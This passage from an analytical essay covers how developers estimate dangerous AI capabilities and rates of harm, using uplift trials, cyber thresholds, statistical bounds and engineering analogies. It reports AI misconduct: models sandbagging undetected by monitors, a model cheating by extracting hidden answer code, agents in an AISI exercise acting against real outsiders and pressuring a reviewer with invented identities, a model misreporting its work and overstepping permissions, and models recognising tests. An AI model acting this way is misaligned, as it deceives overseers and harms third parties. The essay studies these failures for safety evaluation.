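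A low score can also go out of date without any change to the model. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Testing only single agents would have greatly underestimated what the same model could do. Further training can also make a low score out of date, as it did in the years when OpenAI's models improved a great deal with little change in log-perplexity.

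The model may also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that in adversarial tests the model could deliberately underperform without the company's monitors detecting it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra can underperform undetected, but not that it does so unprompted.

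Deliberate underperformance by a model is a bigger problem for the estimate than weak elicitation. Testers can usually get some idea of how much capability weak elicitation has missed by putting in more effort and seeing whether the score rises. If a model is holding back, the score may stay flat however hard they try, so a low score gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. The error could also be largest for the most capable models, which are probably better at recognising a test and hiding what they can do. Developers can therefore rely on a low score only as far as they have separate evidence that the model was trying.

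Passed tests can also mislead. In some of Anthropic's computational biology tasks, meant to test analysis of new pathogens, models scored very highly by finding the answer in published papers or remembering it from training. Testers can check a suspicious success by writing new problems and seeing whether the model solves those too, but they have no equally simple check for a failure.

### Tests as hard as the real thing

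An easy test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring only while models fail it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk quickly stopped being able to provide this reassurance. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and have since clearly overtaken them.

Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest test of a dangerous ability that developers could in principle run and use within a year or so. For biological weapons, a model would guide amateurs through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon, and testers would compare their results with those of amateurs working without a model. For cybersecurity, experts like those in a middling state's hacking programme would use a model to attack consenting organisations and try to match what the best intelligence services have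 done. For persuasion, professional campaigners would use AI to try to beat the lowest known cost of changing a vote, and a randomised experiment would measure whether they had succeeded. A precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

Limit evals are slow and expensive, and Karnofsky doesn't expect developers to run them on every model. Researchers can also use them as a reference when designing cheaper tests. If every model that could pass the limit eval would also pass a cheaper test, then a model that fails the cheaper test after good elicitation would fail the limit eval too. Developers would then need to run the limit eval only once models pass the cheaper test.

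A model that passed a limit eval might still be unable to cause the harm, because a controlled test leaves out some real-world difficulties. Karnofsky argues that developers should nonetheless assume a strong possibility that it can, since they would have no practical way left to find out. That seems right, because the only harder test would be to let the model try to cause the harm.

By the middle of 2025, few developers had run anything close to such a test. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) assessed seven leading companies and credited only Anthropic with running a controlled trial of whether a model helps people make progress towards a weapon.

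### Claude Opus 4 and the zone of ambiguity

In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic says it used the internet as the comparison because it is the easiest alternative for someone without AI.

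*Claude 4*, a technical primer that summarises the system card, gives the scores as 25 percent for the control group and 63 percent for the group with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. Plans made with the model therefore scored about 2.5 times as high, just under the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its limit for acceptable risk. But the margins of error make it uncertain whether Opus 4 was under the limit. If the true scores were 12 and 76 percent, the ratio was 6.3, and if they were 38 and 50 percent, it was only 1.3.

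According to The Stack, a technology news site that quotes the system card, experts who probed Opus 4 noted substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic explained that its policy required these safeguards for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. An inconclusive result was therefore enough to require them. The company described the step as precautionary and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. It also said that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it.

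In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains its capability thresholds. The company wrote that the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are released before such trials finish.

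Anthropic used the same announcement to replace some of its commitments with ones it considered more realistic, which gave it a reason to stress how unclear the thresholds were. But the Opus 4 results support its claim, because a trial with about ten people per group can't distinguish a 2.5-fold improvement from a 2.8-fold one.

### GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity

OpenAI reached a firmer answer about GPT-6 Astra within a month. Its framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, the model can either find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

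On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control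 of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI could decide quickly mainly because testers can safely attack real software on their own computers and see whether the attack works. The expert tests were close to a limit eval. A biology test has to stop well short of the harm, so somebody has to judge how many of the remaining steps a novice could complete.

OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because the first condition requires attacks on many critical systems, and the examples it describes involve a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. A model that can break these could probably break others, but OpenAI published more evidence that Astra can attack well-defended software than that it can attack a wide range of it.

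Google sets an alert level below its threshold to get earlier warning. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level for cybersecurity in spring 2025, and that Google thought revisions in the following few months might reach the threshold.

### From good answers to laboratory work

A model can appear to have a dangerous ability and still be of little help to a person trying to use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety filters off.

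The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five people without AI (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculate that, at the rates they found, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. They therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. From this model, they estimate that AI makes a novice 1.4 times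 as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

In Anthropic's trial, using Opus 4 made written plans about 2.5 times as good. The best estimate of the improvement in hands-on work, from a laboratory trial that included Opus 4 among its models, is much lower. This suggests that tests of knowledge and planning overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work, although the two trials measured success differently. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone use them.

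The trial also had an elicitation problem. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access to it never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, since better tools or more skilled users could get more out of the same models. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

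Later models help more, at least on other tests. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is newer than any model in the laboratory trial. A finding of "no significant difference" from summer 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a 2026 model.

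### What experts think the abilities would do to the risk

Even a reliable measure of how much a model helps novices wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people would try and what would stop them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

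Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. AI probably also had another of the listed abilities, performing well on long questions about creating biological threats. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had already risen fivefold.

The experts also thought that precautions could undo most of such a rise. They put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 0.4 percent if AI had the same ability but developers prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

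Alongside the laboratory trial, the institute ran another survey, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it, both far too high. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. Experts had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test, but they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Both mistakes are understandable if written tests and laboratory work are less closely related than the experts supposed.

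After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, they put the risk at 0.7 percent. They disagreed widely before they learned the result, when a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. The range narrowed once they had seen the result and each other's forecasts, but forecasters can agree and still be wrong, and epidemics of this kind are too rare to check the forecasts against.

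### Eleven hours or 270

The measurements of general ability are in no better shape. In June 2026 METR (2026), the organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete, published three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The reading depends on how METR counts those attempts:

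| Treatment of cheating | Task length at 50% success | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The first row uses METR's standard method, and the figure in the last row is more than 20 times as high. The middle row's range extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is sensible when testing whether the model can do the assigned work. But a model that breaks into the test to find the answer has shown a different skill that matters for safety.

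The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. Once a model can do most of the shorter tasks, its score depends on a few long ones. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data on Sol for several of those long tasks.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on the developer's own figures and assumes that Sol followed the trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication because the post drew on confidential information. METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

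Fermi's estimate of k from his test piles was off by about half the width of the band, but he could correct it by watching the counter as the real pile grew. METR's estimates of Sol's time horizon vary too widely to show whether it ranks above or below Claude Mythos Preview, which had earlier scored at least 16 hours. In biology, Opus 4's results were consistent with a model either above or below Anthropic's threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI could tell which side of the threshold Astra was on, but only after it had built the model.

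## Estimating how often a capable model does harm

A model that can do great harm may still be safe to use if it almost never does any. It may refuse harmful requests, keep to the task people give it, or work behind filters that stop the harm. Its safety then depends on the share of uses in which it does harm, and the obvious way to measure that rate is to run the model many times and count the harmful runs.

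### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a model does harm with probability p on each trial, and that n independent trials produce no harm. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean trials put the rate below 3 percent, and it takes about three million to put it below one in a million. If one of the trials fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

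If a model gave a harmful reply to one in a million requests, every billion requests would bring a thousand harmful replies, and people send language models billions of requests a day. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model will do harm less than once, on average, over a deployment of N uses, a developer needs to run 3N trials without seeing any harm.

Three million trials are feasible when each one is a short reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five small open models each reply 10,000 times to each of 313 harmful requests, which makes 3.13 million replies per model. Running that many trials is much harder when each one is an agent working for hours on a realistic network, and somebody has to check afterwards what it did.

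Aircraft software faces this limit too. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. For six programs whose failure rates had fallen steadily with each repair, they calculated that the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. A chatbot giving short answers is closer to that exception than a flight computer is.

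Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. Confidence that it will run for a billion hours without a failure requires either watching it for about a billion hours or having strong grounds for confidence from outside the test.

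### What has to be added to testing

Littlewood and Strigini examined the possible sources of such grounds and found each of them weak. One is the developer's record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models in a row, the sixth would have an 86 percent probability of being safe, and only if it resembled the others. Another source is mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Adding these kinds of evidence to a long test without failures helps, but Littlewood and Strigini expected no dramatic improvement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

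They advised keeping the safety-critical part of a system small, simple and separate from the rest, and arranging its surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from other safety mechanisms.

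The same advice applies to AI. If a model attempts something harmful once in 1,000 uses, and a separate barrier misses one attempt in 1,000, harm gets through once in a million uses, provided the failures are independent. A developer can support each figure with thousands of trials instead of millions. But the failures may not be independent. In experiments, programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. If the barrier is another language model, and the cases that cause the first model to attempt harm also cause the second to miss one attempt in ten, harm gets through once in 10,000 uses. The developer therefore has to test the barrier on cases where the model attempted harm, and those are rare.

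A model's clean record, like its other test results, goes out of date when the model is trained further. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and that only a long run without failures restores confidence.

### Extrapolating from small tests

A test that finds no harmful replies doesn't distinguish requests that almost produced one from requests that never would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of this information by measuring each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few requests where this probability is highest, and the highest value grows in a regular way as the number of requests increases.

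The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. These scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare each request is, because under fairly general conditions the extremes of a large sample follow one of three known patterns. Extending the line gives the forecast.

In an invented example, the worst request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in requests. It should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The worst request in 10,000 would then elicit a harmful reply about 0.2 percent of the time, the worst in 100,000 about 2 percent, and the worst in a million between 6 and 7 percent. A developer who saw no harmful reply in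 a thousand requests could therefore still predict that one would appear as requests increased.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 requests, this fell to 72 percent. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests rather than just the worst. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large, and a safety margin based on such a forecast would have to be larger than those misses.

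The method also worked when Jones and colleagues tested for misaligned choices by giving a model different standing instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. A model may behave differently when it has tools and a task than when it picks between two written options.

None of the forecasts extended further than three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would mean extending six, and nobody could check the answer beforehand. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. That may hold for ordinary users, whose past requests a developer can sample, but attackers change their requests when the old ones fail.

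Their method needs the elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure when they are low. Angell and colleagues make this cheaper by adjusting the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves often, and then correcting for the adjustment:

rate = average of h × (p / q)

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, p is the probability that the real model would give that reply, and q is the probability that the altered model would. If half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely from the real model, the real model's rate of harm is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate that low, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. The method requires access to the model's internals and works well only if the altered model misbehaves in the same ways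 as the real one.

Their results also show that testing a single reply per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the 313 requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The wording of a request mattered just as much. For one request, a paraphrase that was not meant as an attack raised the harm probability of Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about one in a million to 19 percent. Testers who tried only the original wording would have underestimated the paraphrase's risk by a factor of about 200,000. However, after measuring 30 percent of their 7,725 paraphrases, Angell and colleagues could predict the worst cases among the rest fairly well. This suggests that testers can manage the variation if their tests include it, at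 least for single replies from small models.

### Certificates for a fixed domain

Another approach is to bound a system's behaviour within a stated domain instead of trying to predict it everywhere. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. A developer would then have to show, by sampling, that the system stays under that rate within that range. This separation is useful because it lets the public decide how much risk is acceptable and leaves engineers to determine whether a system meets that limit.

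For example, to test a camera system that has to recognise pedestrians, a tester picks a photograph the system classifies correctly, makes many copies slightly altered with glare or noise, and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these figures follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, the tester can calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest, even if none did in the sample. Averaging over many photographs gives a rate for pedestrians in general, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error.

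Levy and Perl use a failure rate of one in a billion as their example, borrowed from aviation. This is impractical with their inequality, which requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ photographs to bring the sampling error down to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence. At a billion photographs a second, that would take some 70 years. The bell curve could support a smaller figure with fewer samples, but only if it holds far out in the tail, where nobody has data. In tests on networks of about 300 neurons, the method agreed with exact calculation to within 1 percent, which is good evidence that it works for common failures but little evidence that it works for rates near one in a billion.

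The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the stated range, deliberate attacks, or later versions of the system. The method is also poorly suited to language models. When testers introduced typing errors into text, the confidence figures often failed a test for a normal distribution, which ruled out a formal certificate. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values. Levy and Perl present the pedestrian case as a proof of concept and have not certified a working system. Like guaranteed safe AI, the approach looks most useful for narrow systems in settings that people can describe, rather than for agents with internet access.

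### Ten runs out of 122

In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, unintentionally measured how often agents overstep. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

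The table gives 95 percent ranges calculated from AISI's counts, on the assumption that the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10 to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1 to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4 to 15% |

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity. If one run set off several others, there were fewer spontaneous decisions to overstep than the table suggests, and the true ranges are wider.

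The conditions also made such behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake doesn't explain every case, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. But the 8 percent rate comes from a hard hacking task with the safeguards off, and nobody can convert it into a rate for customers using the public versions of these models.

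AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but this is only partly reassuring. If each of the ten runs had an independent chance of causing harm, ten harmless runs would be consistent with a chance as high as 26 percent. AISI also says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful.

The count is strong evidence against the belief that models trained to behave well will stay within a task's limits without being told to. AISI relied on that belief when it decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and says it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A hundred runs are enough to detect a rate of several percent, but if the rate had been one in 10,000, AISI would probably have seen no violations and kept the same setup.

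### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently, and running more trials does not solve this problem.

Suppose that a model does harm at a rate r in real use, but behaves perfectly in the share d of tests that it recognises. After n clean trials, the upper bound on r is

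r ≤ 3 / (n × (1 − d))

If the model recognises none of the trials as tests, three million trials without harm put an upper bound of one in a million on the rate of harm. If it recognises 99 percent of them, the bound rises to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no evidence about the rate in real use. Extrapolating from the worst requests fails for the same reason, since all the probabilities would be measured while the model was behaving better than it might in real use.

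Models could already often tell tests from real use in 2025. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a concern because agents can do the most damage. These figures don't give a value for d, because a model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. But they do make it hard to assume that d is close to zero for the stronger models of 2026.

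Evaluation awareness can also make the estimate too high, because a model that mistakes a real situation for an exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI says that its evidence on what the agents believed is mixed, and that it can't be certain when they understood that their actions were real. If they thought the people they deceived were fictional, the 8 percent figure may overstate how often they would knowingly deceive a real person. Real people would still have been deceived, though, and a model's inability to tell exercises from reality is itself dangerous.

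According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI said in September 2026 that a safety case for training a new model should include tracking evaluation awareness and attempts to game the tests. A more direct remedy is to estimate the rate of harm from real use, where there is no test to recognise. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic to see how close a model is getting to an unwanted behaviour. This approach suits failures that are bad but survivable, because some may happen while the developer is still collecting data.

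### Whether more capable models misbehave less

Developers may not be able to count on misbehaviour becoming rarer as models improve, because how a model is trained seems to matter at least as much as how large it is. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of harmful requests. Meta's model with one billion weights gave at least one harmful answer to 99.5 percent of the requests, and its model with eight billion did so for 74 percent. Two other models, each with about seven billion weights, did so for 64 and 18 percent, a larger difference than the one between Meta's two models.

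*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated the part of a model's error that is the same on every attempt from the part that varies between attempts. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that varied. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, though in several settings larger models were less consistent. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such failures are harder to estimate rates for, because an inconsistent fault may not appear until the model has been in use for months, whereas a consistent one shows up in the first few trials.

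The clearest recent case of a newer model behaving worse is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month before, the new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

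OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base, which suggests that it blames the later training rather than the pretraining. If that is right, log-perplexity would not have predicted the problem, since the bad model and its better successors would start from the same value. The episode also shows that tests can catch a regression before release.

A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't always mean less risk, either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview called it the best-aligned model the company had released, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because

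expected harm = number of uses × rate of misbehaviour × damage each time

Suppose an older model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses and each case costs $1,000 to put right, while a newer one misbehaves once in 100,000 uses and each case costs $100,000. The newer model misbehaves a tenth as often but does ten times as much harm over the same number of uses. People also tend to give more access and less supervision to a model they trust, which increases the harm further.

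If a model could do ten times as much damage, the rate at which it does harm has to be ten times lower to keep the expected harm constant. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low requires ten times as many trials with no harm. Those trials also have to be longer and more realistic, because the most damaging things a model can do take the most steps.

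## Raising capability in steps without crossing the edge

Even if neither theory nor testing can locate an upper edge in advance, developers can try to approach it from the safe side in small steps, measuring after each one. Nuclear engineers, cancer doctors and machine-learning researchers already have rules that limit how large the next step may be.

### Loading a reactor

Engineers who load fuel into a reactor place a neutron source in it and count the neutrons that result. While k is below 1, the fuel multiplies the source's neutrons by the same factor that applied to Fermi's pile:

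M = 1 / (1 − k)

M grows without limit as k approaches 1, so a graph of M doesn't show clearly where the reactor will become critical. Engineers therefore plot 1/M, which equals 1 − k and falls to zero at that point. Suppose that each unit of fuel adds 0.01 to k:

| Fuel loaded | k | M | 1/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |

Between the first two rows, 1/M falls by 0.3 over 30 units of fuel. At that rate it will fall the remaining 0.2 over the next 20 units, so the reactor will become critical at 100. The engineers know this with only 80 units loaded, and the reading at 90 confirms it. They don't need to know k or the strength of the source. The count rate is proportional to M, so they can divide the first count by each later one and get a line that also reaches zero at 100 units.

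In practice, the plotted line often bends. In a worked example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), an operator withdraws a control rod instead of adding fuel. The counter reads 50 a second at the start and 55 with the rod two inches out. A line through the inverses of those two counts reaches zero at 22 inches, which is the first estimate of the critical point. The next reading, 67 at four inches, lowers the estimate to about 13 inches, and later readings agree. An operator who trusted the first estimate and withdrew the rod two thirds of that distance would have passed the critical point before stopping at about 15 inches.

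Zsolnay (2020), in *Critical and Subcritical Experiments Using the Training Nuclear Reactor*, gives students in Budapest a rule that guards against this. They draw a line through the last two points and move only a third or a quarter of the predicted distance. In the example above, a third of the way from 2 inches to 22 is just under 9 inches, well short of critical. Zsolnay warns that the estimate will be too high if the detector barely registers the first additions of fuel, or if the pieces that raise k the most go in last.

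The operator also has to wait after each step, because the neutron count takes time to reach its new level. The count comes within 1 percent of its final value after about 7 neutron generations when k is 0.5, 44 when k is 0.9, and 460 when k is 0.99. An operator who reads the counter too soon will underestimate k, and the error is largest near the edge.

This plot predicts the point at which a reactor reaches k = 1, the lower edge of its operating band. A crew loading fuel doesn't want to reach even that edge by surprise. Above it, the crew can use the doubling time to tell when the upper edge is near, as Fermi's team could with his pile.

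### Raising the dose of a new drug

Doctors who give a new cancer drug to people for the first time have no equation for the dose at which it becomes too toxic. They start at a dose that looks safe from animal studies or earlier experience, and most often raise it by the 3+3 rule, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to a pharmacology course in Brussels in 1972. Under this rule, they treat three patients at a time and watch for a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect serious enough to count against raising the dose.

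*Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* gives the rule, which depends on how many of the three patients have such a side effect. If none does, the next three patients get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors raise the dose only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the trial stops, and the maximum tolerated dose is the next level down.

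Suppose the doses are 60, 120, 200 and 300 milligrams. Nobody in the first two groups has a serious side effect. At 200, one of three patients does, so the doctors treat three more at 200, and all three are fine. They go up to 300 and stop when two of three patients have serious side effects. The maximum tolerated dose is 200, and finding it took 15 patients, three of whom had serious side effects.

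Groups this small often miss the edge. If a dose seriously harms a share p of patients, the chance that the doctors go higher is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

This probability is 91 percent when p is 10 percent, 49 percent when p is 30 percent, and 17 percent when p is 50 percent. Doctors accept this because they are looking for a dose that seriously harms perhaps a fifth to a third of patients, and because the patients have volunteered and usually have advanced cancer. An overshoot harms a few people, and then the doctors lower the dose. The rule would be useless for a hazard that could happen only once.

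It also misses harm that takes a long time to appear. *Integrating artificial intelligence in drug discovery and early drug development* notes that these trials mostly record acute side effects over a short period and give little information about long-term safety.

Doctors don't always follow the rule either. *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* lists the departures in a trial of quercetin, a plant compound, in 52 cancer patients. The investigators raised the dose from 945 to 1,400 milligrams per square metre of body surface although a patient at 945 had just had a dose-limiting toxicity. Later they kept it at 1,400 after toxicities in two successive groups. They may have had good medical reasons, but the case shows how easily people can find a reason to continue despite a written rule.

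### Expanding a safe region by algorithm

SafeOpt, a machine-learning algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, addresses the same problem. An engineer might use it to tune a robot's controller without trying a setting that makes the robot crash. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes how the algorithm works and where it fails.

Let f(x) be the robot's performance at setting x, and let h be the lowest safe performance. The engineer has to supply h, at least one setting known to be safe, and a number L, the most that f can change when x changes by one unit. Using L assumes that performance varies smoothly.

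The program fits a curve to the measurements so far, and for each setting calculates a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound that should enclose the true f(x) with high probability. It then adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if, for some x already in the set,

ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

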